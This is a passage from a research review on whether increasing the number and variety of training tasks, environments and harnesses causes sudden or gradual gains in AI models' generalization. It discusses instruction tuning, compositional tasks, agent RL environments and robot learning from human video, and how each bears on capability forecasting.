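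Models tuned on few instructions got only the copying cases right. With more instructions, they also learned to replace and encrypt. A model that copied every sentence would score 40% overall, so a reader who saw only that score could have concluded that the model had partly learned the task.

*Only-IF* (2024), by the same three researchers, extended the work to algebra. They tuned Mistral 7B, another open model, on 50,000 examples of applying a rule such as

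a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b)

to part of a longer expression. For instance, the model had to recognise that (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)² has the right form, with a = 2x + 5 and b = 3y − 6. With the number of examples fixed, training on more rules improved accuracy on new ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a clear benefit but give no threshold for this task.

They also tested real programming problems. A model tuned on 20,000 coding examples averaged 64.2 on standard coding tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the score to 67.1, higher than the 66.4 of a model tuned on 75,000 coding examples. When they replaced 5,000, the score fell back to 64.5. This supports the weak claim, but the improvement is only a few points, and the scores show a peak instead of a threshold.

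### Collections of real instructions

The first large studies turned existing language data sets into instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this with 62 data sets and sorted them into 12 clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis. To test the resulting model, FLAN, on one kind of task, they kept the whole cluster for that kind of task out of training.

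Wei and colleagues tuned a model with 137 billion weights on one to seven clusters of tasks and tested it on three other clusters. The average score rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Since they added the largest clusters first, the number of tasks and the number of kinds of task rose together. Seven points are also too few to tell a steady rise from a series of small jumps.

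Model size made a more striking difference. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion weights, but worsened it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Later work found large gains from tuning in smaller models, which suggests that this result did not reflect a general threshold in model size.

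In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. They trained models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 others. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how closely answers matched reference answers. An untuned model with 11 billion weights scored 30.2, whereas a model with 3 billion weights, tuned on 128 tasks, scored 48.4. The 8-billion-weight limit therefore seems to have been specific to FLAN's model and training data.

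The score rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Giving the model more than 64 examples of each task barely helped, which means the gains came mainly from the extra tasks rather than the extra data. T5-large, which is about a quarter of the size of the 3-billion-weight model, scored 48.0 with all 757 tasks. That nearly matched the larger model's score with 128 tasks, about a sixth as many.

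*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) extended the range to 1,836 tasks and five model sizes. The held-out test was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Scores again rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, and only the smallest model's score peaked before the number of tasks reached 1,836.

Longpre and colleagues also included the same eight tasks in every training set. Performance on these tasks peaked when the training set contained around 200 tasks in total and then declined, although larger models peaked later and declined less. The decline resembles the regression experiments, in which models that generalised did slightly worse on their training tasks. A simpler explanation is that each of the eight tasks received a smaller share of the training as the number of tasks grew.

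### A jump inside a smooth average

All these trends are averages over many kinds of task. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, gave separate scores for each kind. They tuned a model with 30 billion weights on between 16 and 1,531 tasks, using 2,000 training steps each time. These are some of the scores when the prompt contained only an instruction, with no examples:

| Training tasks | Average of all categories | MMLU | Cause and effect |
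|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.7 | 25.4 | 17.1 |
| 64 | 33.4 | 26.4 | 21.2 |
| 256 | 37.7 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| 1,024 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 55.3 |
| 1,531 | 44.7 | 39.3 | 62.1 |

The average score rises fairly smoothly up to 1,024 tasks. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25, performance barely changes until 256 tasks and then improves by 11 points. The score for identifying causes and effects jumps by 30 points between 64 and 256 tasks.

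A forecaster who had only the first three rows could have predicted the average but not the MMLU score. A straight line through the first three averages, plotted against the logarithm of the number of tasks, gives 42.3 at 1,024 tasks, close to the actual 44.5. The same method gives 28.1 for MMLU, more than 10 points too low. The compute-based forecasts of GSM8K scores in the first section failed in the same way.

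The two jumps probably have different causes. When the prompt included five worked examples, the cause-and-effect score was already 50.3 with 16 training tasks and rose gradually to about 60. The model could evidently do much of the task from the start, and tuning may have mainly taught it to answer correctly without examples. On MMLU, five examples made little difference. The score was still only 25.2 with 256 training tasks and reached 34.5 with 1,024.

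The MMLU jump is the best sign of a threshold in these collections, but it is weak evidence. Iyer and colleagues report one set of tasks of each size, so the gain could come from a few useful tasks that happened to be in the larger set. In a separate experiment, training on the four largest categories (673 tasks) gave an MMLU score of 38.4, while training on all 93 categories gave 39.3. A wide range of categories was therefore unnecessary to reach a similar score, and the relevant tasks may have been concentrated in a few.

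### More recent models

Later models could still fail on unfamiliar instructions. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) studied precise constraints, such as using a certain word at least three times. Many models scored above 80% on IFEval, a popular test with 25 types of constraint. On 58 new types, leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the familiar types.

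They then used reinforcement learning to train models on 29 other constraint types plus 5 to 25 of the IFEval types. A larger and more varied set helped, although the number of IFEval types had less effect on the new test. Their full method raised one 8-billion-weight model's score on the new types from 28.9 to 45.9. A range of 34 to 54 types is too narrow to show whether there is a threshold.

The wording of instructions can matter as well as their number. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models tuned on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, had trouble when the experimenters renamed the moves. Training with more varied prompts largely fixed this, even though the puzzle stayed the same.

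Studies with more instructions have also found gradual gains. *REFINE-AF* (2025) used a language model to generate new instructions, and scores on Super-NaturalInstructions rose gradually as the number of instructions increased. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 workplace tasks from 612 occupations and tuned models with 4, 27 and 35 billion weights on them. They found diminishing returns in experiments with up to 110,000 tasks, and larger models benefited more from additional tasks.

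Each added workplace task brought more training data with it, so this experiment can't separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered a lot, and a forecast based only on the number of tasks would miss it. Tuning raised the 35-billion-weight model by 686 points on Elo, a rating scale based on comparisons between models. In a separate comparison, using a stronger model to demonstrate the same tasks added 235 points.

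*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found that two recent open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, had almost no ability to combine operations at first and began to do so successfully between about 90 and 180 training steps. But this change occurred as training continued, not as the number of tasks increased.

None of these experiments kept the total amount of data fixed while varying the number of tasks in small steps over a wide range. Their results therefore fit either a gradual improvement or a jump that the measurements missed.

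### Why a jump could be hidden

One possible reason is that pre-training already supplies many tasks. A model trained on a large part of the internet may be well past its threshold before tuning begins, and tuning may mainly teach it how to respond. The cause-and-effect scores fit this explanation. FLAN's results also fit, since tuning improved performance on only three of seven reasoning tasks that resembled ordinary text prediction. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), replacing meaningful answer labels with neutral ones hurt both tuned and untuned models, which suggests that tuned models still relied heavily on what they learned in pre-training.

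Researchers could test this explanation by saving copies of a model at different points in pre-training and tuning each one on different numbers of tasks. If the explanation is right, the early copies should show a jump that later copies do not. A test that needs less compute would compare familiar tasks with invented ones, such as the encrypted replacements, in the same model.

Averaging could also hide jumps. Suppose a test covers 100 abilities, each of which appears suddenly at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000 tasks. That range contains about ten doublings, so each doubling adds about ten abilities and raises the average score by about ten points. This is the kind of log-linear trend found in the large collections.

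Averaging over training runs can also make a sharp threshold look gradual when nearly every run close to the threshold either clearly succeeds or clearly fails, as in the scrambled-image experiments. The remedy is to report each ability and each run separately, at closely spaced numbers of tasks and with several random selections of tasks. The OPT-IML scores are a start, but the number of tasks mostly rises fourfold from one row to the next, so a transition like the one in the string experiments, from 300 to 1,000 rules, could fit entirely between two rows.

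A third possibility is that task labels are the wrong thing to count. Wang and colleagues list 269 tasks in the CrossFit collection and 176 in PromptSource, whereas Iyer and colleagues list 159 and 280 for the same collections. Some of the difference may come from changes to the collections, but researchers also define tasks differently. For example, they can reverse a question-answering task by asking the model to write a question for a given answer. When Longpre and colleagues removed such reversed tasks, one model's MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, so it matters whether these count as separate tasks.

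Labelling the tasks differently would only move a jump to a different number of tasks as a single data set grew. But labels could make the jump look gradual when researchers combine results from several data sets, because two sets with 400 labelled tasks may contain very different numbers of distinct ones. Researchers could recount the tasks under several definitions and check whether any of them makes the curves from different data sets align. They could also add near-copies of existing rules to the string experiment, where they know the number of distinct rules, and see how much more gradual the jump looks.

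There may also be no jump. If separate scores still rose gradually in all these tests, forecasters would do better to extend the log-linear trend than to look for a threshold.

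## How many combinations of skills can a few training tasks unlock?

The string-replacement experiments counted every rule as a separate task. But many tasks are built from the same steps, so the number of tasks can greatly overstate how much a model has to learn. Suppose each task is to translate a word ten times in a row, such as into French, then German, then French again. With four languages to choose from at each step, there are 4¹⁰ tasks, or about a million. A model could do them all if it could translate into each of the four languages and carry out the translations in order.

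### Learning the parts

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, calculated how many training tasks such a family requires. Each task has T steps with D choices at each step, so there are D^T tasks. They proved that a suitable learner can identify a new task at least 98% of the time after training on

n = D ln(100DT)

tasks drawn at random.

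The proof counts each choice at each step as one part, which gives DT parts. The chance that n random tasks all miss a particular part is (1 − 1/D)^n, which is less than e^(−n/D). The chance that they miss at least one part is therefore less than DTe^(−n/D), and setting this bound to 1% gives the formula. Once training has included every part, a new task only combines known parts in a new way.

The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each training task and enough examples of the new task in the prompt. It doesn't show that a transformer learns this way, so Abedsoltan and colleagues also ran experiments.

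### Parity with written steps

Their main test was sparse parity, the problem on which Kim and colleagues' transformer plateaued for a million steps. Here, the inputs are zeros and ones, and each task has a hidden set of positions. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise.

The examples can also include the intermediate steps, a format known as chain of thought. For the input 10110 and hidden positions 1, 3 and 4, the model writes the running answer after each position: 1, then 0, then 1. Each step involves only one new position, so with 15 variables D is 15. The formula then gives:

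| Hidden positions (out of 15) | Possible tasks | Training tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 455 | 126 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 134 |
| 7 | 6,435 | 139 |

The number of possible tasks grows 14-fold from the first row to the last, while the number needed for training grows by only a tenth.

Small transformers behaved much as the formula predicts. With seven hidden positions, about 122 training tasks were enough for over 95% accuracy on a random sample of 200 of the more than 6,300 unseen tasks. Accuracy rose in nearly the same way for every set size from three to seven. The total number of training examples stayed at 20,000, so the improvement came from more tasks rather than more data.

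Two other families gave similar results. In one, each task was a sequence of additions and multiplications, and a few hundred training tasks were enough for a family of over 33 million tasks. In the other, the chain of translations, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain. This is faster than the formula predicts, possibly because small errors build up from step to step.

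### When the steps are hidden

Without written steps, the transformers did only slightly better than chance on new parity tasks, no matter how many tasks they had trained on. This test used two hidden positions out of ten, which allows only 45 tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformers struggled even with new inputs for those tasks.

In the theory, if a model is trained only on final answers, each task has a single step with a separate choice for every possible set of positions. For seven positions out of 15, that gives 6,435 choices (D) and one step (T). No two tasks share a part, so training would have to include all of them. Writing out the steps reduces the number of training tasks needed to about 2% of the family.

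*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast with a different kind of task. Each of its six functions replaced every letter with another according to a random table, and each task applied some of these functions in a given order. Models trained only on final outputs scored 0% on new orders, even when a task had just two functions, while models trained on the intermediate outputs were nearly perfect.

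Models can sometimes combine what they know even when the steps are hidden. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained models on one fixed task with two hidden steps. The first step used a random table to combine two symbols into a third, and the second used another table to combine that result with one more symbol to give the answer. With 50 symbols, the models jumped from failing on new combinations to complete success at around 20,000 examples. Unlike the models in the other two studies, which faced new tasks, these had to handle new inputs to a familiar task.

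The data needed grew as a power of the number of symbols. For three hidden steps, the exponent was 2.58, so doubling the symbols required about six times as many examples. Writing out the steps lowered the exponent to 1.76, so doubling the symbols required about 3.4 times as many. Without written steps, the exponent was almost the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, which suggests that forecasters can use small models to learn how the requirement grows. But when one symbol affected the answer through two different steps, models failed even after training on nearly every combination, and written steps only partly solved the problem.

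### Which parts training must include

Training on many tasks doesn't help a model with new ones that need a part missing from all the training tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues showed this with tasks defined by three hidden positions out of ten, which allows 120 tasks. They left out the 20 tasks in which the second hidden position was number 5 and trained a model on the other 100. The model scored 45.6% on the missing tasks, which is about chance, even though its training had included number 5 as the first or third hidden position.

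The model still scored 96.2% on tasks containing both 4 and 6 when training left out all such tasks. It had seen each number separately in the places where it was needed.

Pruthi and colleagues turned this all-or-nothing test into a gradual one by making some functions more common at certain positions in training than in testing. Accuracy fell as the mismatch grew, even for models that wrote out their steps. With the letter tables, changing between training and testing which functions appeared next to each other had little effect except in extreme cases.

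Pairs seem to matter more in robotics. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Every training set included each object, container and button at least once, and the total number of demonstrations was fixed. In one comparison, success on unseen tasks was under 1% after training on four tasks, 24% after eight and 82% after 16. Training on 16 tasks chosen to include every pair exactly once gave 78.2% success on unseen tasks, close to the 78.6% from training on all 64. The robot received the whole instruction at once, which may be why it needed training on the pairs and the parity model did not.

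Practising a missing skill by itself may not be enough. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) withheld one skill from reinforcement learning in experiments on string transformations. Adding exercises on that skill alone did not make up for the omission, but adding combinations that used it did.

### Different tasks that are really the same

Some tasks look like combinations but have a simpler equivalent. For example, flipping an image left to right and then top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* compared 100 training programs that needed two steps with 100 that a one-step program could replace. A model trained on the first set solved about 18% of new two-step problems within 64 attempts, while one trained on the second set solved at most 1%.

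Such equivalents can also make a test misleading. When Pruthi and colleagues used ordinary string functions, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels, models trained only on final outputs appeared to handle many new orders of these functions because different orders often gave the same result. Accuracy was close to zero when no test task had an equivalent in training, and rose to about 80% when all of them did. A forecaster who relied on the higher score alone would conclude that the model had already crossed a threshold for combining functions.

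### How long the training fragments must be

The D^T result applies to new tasks with the same number of steps as those in training. Longer tasks are harder. In the program-writing experiment, 250 two-step examples raised success on new two-step problems smoothly from zero to 34%, but success on three-step problems reached only 2%.

Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, measured how much of a long chain a model has to see at once in training. Each letter in a chain had a numerical value calculated from the one before. For example, if B is A + 1 and C is B + 2, then A = 100 gives B = 101 and C = 103. The model trained only on short fragments of a chain, mixed with unrelated letters, and then had to write out a whole chain of 5, 10 or 15 letters.

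Models did poorly when the fragments were shorter than 0.3 of the full chain, and accuracy came close to 100% once the fragments reached that length. A ten-letter chain therefore required fragments of about three letters. Two-letter fragments can include every link in the chain, so seeing all the links was not enough. Yin and Wang attribute the change to longer fragments making the training data more similar to the test. Larger models showed the same pattern, although the 0.3 figure is based on only a few combinations of fragment and chain length.

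The models also needed at least one worked example of a full chain in the prompt. Without it, they could still calculate each value from the one before, but they couldn't identify which letter came next. The threshold here is in the length of the fragments, so a developer could add any number of two-letter fragments without reaching it.

### When separate facts join up

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tried to predict when a model starts to combine words it has never seen together. They invented a language with a simple grammar, 900 entities (such as "man" or "telephone") and 18,000 properties (such as "tall" or "walks"). The entities and properties belong to ten classes, and only those in the same class can go together, so a man can walk but a telephone cannot. Each entity is linked to only 15% of the properties in its class, so the model has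 to infer that the others are valid.

One can draw this as a bipartite graph, with entities on one side, properties on the other, and a line from each entity to every property it has appeared with in training. If "man" has appeared with "tall" and "walks", and "lawyer" with "tall", then a path leads from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walks". The model could use this path to infer that lawyers walk.

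Early in training the graph consists of many small clusters. Percolation theory describes when they merge into one large cluster. Suppose that there are A entities and B properties, and that each possible line is present with probability q. An entity then has about qB lines to properties, and each property has about qA lines to entities. A cluster keeps growing if the product of these numbers is greater than 1:

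q²AB > 1

This happens when the graph has about √(AB) lines. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,000 lines out of 16 million possible pairs.

New sentences add lines throughout training, so the theory predicts that the time to onset will grow in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. With four times as many properties, the onset should take twice as long to arrive. Lubana and colleagues trained models with different numbers of properties, and the point at which the models began to infer valid descriptions moved as predicted. At that point, scores that had been nearly flat began to rise steadily. They reached 30–35%, whereas memorising the pairs seen by then would have given at most 20%.

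The prediction failed for another ability, putting scrambled sentences back in order. Its onset grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties delayed it eightfold instead of the predicted twofold. Lubana and colleagues don't explain why. The theory also predicts only how much the onset shifts, so a forecaster would have to observe the onset in one run before predicting it in another.

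The models practised the same three types of task throughout: writing sentences, unscrambling them and building them from given words. New abilities appeared because training connected more of the words.

### Forecasting from parts

When tasks share steps, the threshold depends on whether training covers the parts in the places where new tasks use them, and on whether the model is given the intermediate steps. A forecaster who counts whole tasks can predict an ability too late or too early. Suppose the number of parity tasks in training doubles every year. A forecaster who thought training had to include all 6,435 would expect the ability almost six years later than one who knew that 122 were enough. For the arithmetic family of 33 million tasks, the same mistake would add about 17 years. But a forecaster who assumed that 100 of the 120 smaller parity tasks were enough would predict success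 on tasks where the model performs at chance.

The ability could also appear without any change in the number of training tasks. If a developer added written steps to existing tasks, a model could start to solve thousands of new tasks, and a forecaster who tracked only the number of training tasks would have no warning.

A better forecast would track the component skills that an ability requires. For finding flaws in software, a forecaster would first have to identify the steps, then check that training includes each one in a suitable context and in long enough sequences. Measures of the effective number of tasks may remove some duplicates, but they would not necessarily show that an essential step is missing.

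## What happens when agents and robots train in more environments?

The transformers in the last section learned tasks that researchers had built from known parts. AI agents train on looser collections of environments, such as puzzles, coding problems and websites, and nobody has a full list of their parts. Developers add environments and check whether performance on unfamiliar ones improves.

One environment can hold a single task or thousands, so Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate adding tasks from adding environments. Adding tasks means setting new goals under the same rules, such as asking a web agent to find a hotel as well as a flight. Adding environments means changing the rules, meaning which actions the agent can take, how the world responds, or what the agent observes. They argue that only new rules teach an agent to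 adapt when the rules change, but they did not test this experimentally. The studies below vary tasks, rules or both.

### From one puzzle to 256

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) ran the closest language-model equivalent of the regression experiments. They wrote 400 environments, each a program that generates endless problems of one kind and checks the answers. The model sorts a list of numbers in one environment, solves a Sudoku in another, and integrates a function in a third. It has to reason its way to each answer without running code.

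The researchers kept 50 environments for testing and trained four small language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. One model had 7 billion weights and the other three had 1.5 billion each. Each larger set included all the smaller ones, and the training set-up was otherwise identical.

Accuracy on the held-out environments rose at every step for all four models. The rise looks steady, but there are only four points. The last step multiplies the number of environments by 16, so a sudden jump at, say, 60 environments would look the same as a gradual improvement.

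The single environment was multiplication. The program could generate unlimited problems, and it introduced longer numbers whenever the model solved 90% of the hardest problems so far. The model still did worse on the held-out environments than models trained on more kinds of problem. Extra multiplication gives little practice at finding a route through a network or abandoning a wrong guess in a puzzle. Zeng and colleagues conclude that more data cannot replace a wider range of environments.

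Each training step used 128 problems, so 400 steps used 51,200. With one environment, all of these were multiplication problems, while with 256 environments the model saw only about 200 problems of each kind.

Some of the improvement may come from training environments that closely resemble the test environments. Judging by their names, the held-out CountdownClose resembles CountdownEqual, and the held-out SkyscraperPuzzle resembles SkyscraperSumPuzzle. CountdownEqual and SkyscraperSumPuzzle were used in training only in the set of 256 environments. A forecaster would want to know whether that last increase taught the models to reason more generally or just added tasks similar to the test. To find out, researchers could remove every closely similar environment from training and repeat the test.

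The difficulty of the problems also mattered. All four models did worse when they trained on the same 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty instead of adaptive difficulty. Two developers with the same number of environments could therefore get quite different results.

A further test started with a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of chip time on about 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 hours on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised it by only 0.49 points, so the amount of compute does not explain the difference. But the two sets of problems differed in many ways besides variety, including whether the difficulty adapted to the model.

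### Four kinds of coding problem

A cleaner test of the weak claim keeps the number of problems fixed. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 20,000 problems from one environment, in which it had to write a program that matched given examples. They trained a second copy on 5,000 problems from that environment and 5,000 from each of three others, in which the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or find an input that would make a program fail a test.

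The copy trained on four environments did better on mathematics benchmarks, although it had not trained on any mathematics problems. On coding problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The other copy improved on easy coding problems but got worse at medium ones, a problem the four-environment copy avoided.

Adding more problems of the same general kind helped much less. Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real coding-contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000, but performance levelled off early with both amounts. The comparison of one environment with four supports the weak claim, but two data points are too few to show a threshold.

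### Websites the agent has never seen

Users will send web agents to sites that were not in their training. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) collected 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites and trained an agent that reads screenshots and then clicks, types and scrolls. They tested it on 1,167 tasks, each on a different website that was not used in training.

Before training, the model completed 26.2% of the test tasks. To measure the effect of breadth, the experimenters sorted the training tasks into 24 subject areas and trained the agent on a random half of the areas, which contained 53% of the tasks. Its success rate peaked at 31.0%, a gain of 4.8 points, compared with 34.5%, a gain of 8.3 points, when it trained on every area.

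Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to the breadth of the training tasks rather than repetition, because the agents made only about 36,000 training attempts and even the smaller set had roughly 150,000 tasks. That argument is weaker for hard tasks, which made up about a thirtieth of the collection but 30% of the attempts. An agent trained on half the subject areas would have tried each hard task about twice on average, while one trained on all the subject areas would have tried each about once. Chance could also account for part of the gap, since a test of 1,167 tasks has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

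Other choices had effects of a similar size. Drawing tasks evenly from the whole collection, instead of favouring hard ones, raised the peak from 34.5% to 38.2%. Lowering the number of actions allowed per attempt then raised it to 42.9%, a larger gain than doubling the subject areas produced. A forecaster who attributed the whole rise from 26.2% to 42.9% to diversity would greatly overestimate its effect.

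New websites mostly add tasks under Zhang, Kong and colleagues' definition, because the agent always uses the same browser actions. Websites are easier to add when the agent trains on copies of them. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) stores real pages for an agent to replay and uses a language model to create others. Its agent, trained on thousands of environments and tasks, outperformed open models of similar size on several web benchmarks. Those models also differed from it in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of environments.

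### Changing the software around the agent

An agent's rules depend partly on its harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools, shows it the results of its actions and manages its memory. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the harness but kept the tasks the same. They divided the harness into five components and wrote three versions of each, for a total of 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. One version, for example, gives the tools meaningless names and adds fake tools that do nothing.

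They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 1, 3, 18 or all 243 harnesses, with the same training budget each time. They also tried two ways of choosing the 18. One was random, and the other was balanced, so that every pair of component versions appeared equally often. These are the percentages of tasks completed on two benchmarks, using 18 harnesses that were not in any of these smaller training sets by design of the balanced test:

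| Harnesses in training | ClawGym-Bench | PinchBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| 18, random | 47.9 | 51.3 |
| 18, balanced | 52.8 | 56.2 |

Scores rise with the number of harnesses up to 18 and then fall. Training on all 243 gave worse results than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used in the test. The fixed training budget probably explains this. Training used 16 tasks per step for 300 steps, so each of the 18 harnesses got about 267 tasks and each of the 243 got about 20. Having too many tasks for the training budget had a similar effect in the scrambled-image experiments.

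The choice of harnesses mattered as much as the number, so a forecaster who only counted harnesses would miss this effect. On ClawGym-Bench, training on 18 random harnesses gave slightly worse results than training on three that together included every version of every component. Covering every pair also helped the simulated robot in the last section.

The benefit extended to Claude Code, a commercial harness outside the 243, but was smaller there. On ClawGym-Bench, moving from one harness to three added 4.8 points, and moving to the balanced 18 added another 1.6. As harnesses are added, the score levels off and then falls.

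### Robots that learn from videos of people

The strongest claim of a threshold in this area comes from robotics. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked when a robot can learn from recordings of a person doing a task. Their model turns camera images and a written command into movements. Human hands look and move differently from robot grippers, so a model may fail to connect the two.

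They pre-trained the model at six levels of diversity. The first used no robot data, the next four used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the scene and task combinations in the target robots' data, and the sixth added data from many other robot bodies. They then fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on robot data from similar tasks and the other on the same kind of robot data plus a few hours of human recordings.

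Each of the four tests involved something that only the human recordings showed. With the most diverse pre-training, the scores were:

| Test | Shown only by people | Robot data alone | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

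Models with no robot pre-training, or with 25% of the combinations, gained nothing from the recordings, while those with 75% or more gained substantially. On the dresser test, models with up to 50% gained nothing, and the recordings may have made them worse. Kareer and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges once diversity passes a critical threshold.

The data fit a threshold, but also a gradual rise that starts too small to detect. Each score came from 20 to 40 trials. On a pass-or-fail test with that many trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 8 to 11 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 11 to 16 points. A real ten-point gain at the 25% level could easily have gone unnoticed.

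The amount of pre-training data appears to have grown along with its diversity, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. The levels are also percentages of one company's data, so another developer would need to know how many scenes and tasks the threshold represents in order to apply it.

More diverse pre-training barely improved egg sorting when the model had only robot data, but it greatly increased how much the model gained from human recordings. Between the 50% diversity level and the highest one, a test of the robot-only model would have shown no progress. An evaluator would have had to fine-tune the model on human recordings to discover the change.

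### A later study of human video

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) reversed the design. They kept the robot data fixed and trained models on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of about 1,850 hours of human video. They then measured how accurately each model predicted a robot's movements.

The error in wrist position fell fairly steadily as the amount of data increased, without a jump. Going from 1% to 100% of the data reduced it by about 20% on a real two-armed robot and 15% in a simulated kitchen. The model was of the same general type that Kareer and colleagues used. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position, which are parts of the same skill, did not improve consistently with more data.

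This neither confirms nor contradicts the robot threshold, because the two studies varied different things. The models in the later study may all have had enough robot data to benefit from human video, in which case one would expect a smooth curve. To test the threshold directly, researchers would have to vary both the diversity of the robot data and the amount of human video in the same study.

The later study complicates the explanation for the threshold. Kareer and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of human and robot data began to overlap as pre-training became more diverse, and they suggest that this overlap makes the transfer possible. Yuan and colleagues saw human and robot representations move closer together in the same type of model. But they also trained models that predict future video as well as movements, and those improved nearly as much on the real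 robot (19%) without this convergence. Overlap may therefore help some models without being necessary, which makes it a doubtful early sign of the ability.

The variety of video also mattered. Pre-training on a single source of human video gave wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as pre-training on a mixture of sources of similar size. Yuan and colleagues caution that the robot supervision also differed between the two conditions, so variety can't account for the whole gap.

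### What developers have published

Reports on commercial models give totals that measure different things. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) gives more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes over 3,000 real software tools and 20,000 synthetic ones. Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3-Coder (2025) mentions 20,000 environments running in parallel, which could include many copies of the same one. A forecaster can't plot these numbers on one axis, and a single total for each model wouldn't show how its abilities change as environments are added.

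Even totals in the same unit can mislead. Two of WebGym's sources are close in size, with 146,441 and 128,499 tasks, but the first covers 146,348 websites and the second covers 13. In the combined collection, the 20 most common websites account for about half of all tasks.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists scaling laws for environments as a subject for future research and calls the measurement of environment diversity under-researched. Forecasters therefore lack both an established scaling curve and an agreed measure of diversity.

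### The Mechanize forecast

Mechanize sells training environments to AI developers. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), its founders forecast that training on thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They compared this ability to the in-context learning of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and expected it to require environments of far greater scale and variety than were then available.

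The company would profit if developers believed this forecast, so it should be checked against evidence from people who do not sell environments. That evidence supports the forecast's direction. Training in more kinds of environment improved performance on unfamiliar puzzles, mathematics problems and websites, sometimes even when the number of training problems did not increase.

These results give much less support to the idea of a sudden, broad change. Performance on held-out puzzles rose at each step up to 256 environments, but the steps were too far apart to reveal a jump. The harness experiment showed that more variety can make a model worse if the training budget stays the same. The robot result is the closest to what Mechanize predicts, but it concerns one ability and rests on few trials. A steady gain with each doubling, like the one in the instruction-tuning studies, would fit most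 of these results equally well. More environments would then keep helping, but there would be no sudden change to forecast.

Developers have since trained models on thousands of environments, so researchers can now test the forecast. They could train copies of one model on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 environments, with enough compute at each level for the model to learn from all of them. They would need to exclude environments that closely resemble the test environments from training, and report results for each test environment separately, because an average could hide the jumps that Mechanize expects.

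## How can task diversity be measured in real training data?

Researchers have proposed several measures that could replace the totals developers publish. These measures start from a list of tasks, the text itself, the abilities a developer wants, or the behaviour of a trained model.

### Effective counts

Counting tasks directly requires labeling them, which is rarely possible for ordinary text. Tables are an exception because predicting one column from the others is a task, so a new column adds tasks, while a new row only adds an example. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) varied the number of tasks while keeping the rows and columns fixed, and found that models trained on more tasks did better on new data. This supports the weak claim on real data.

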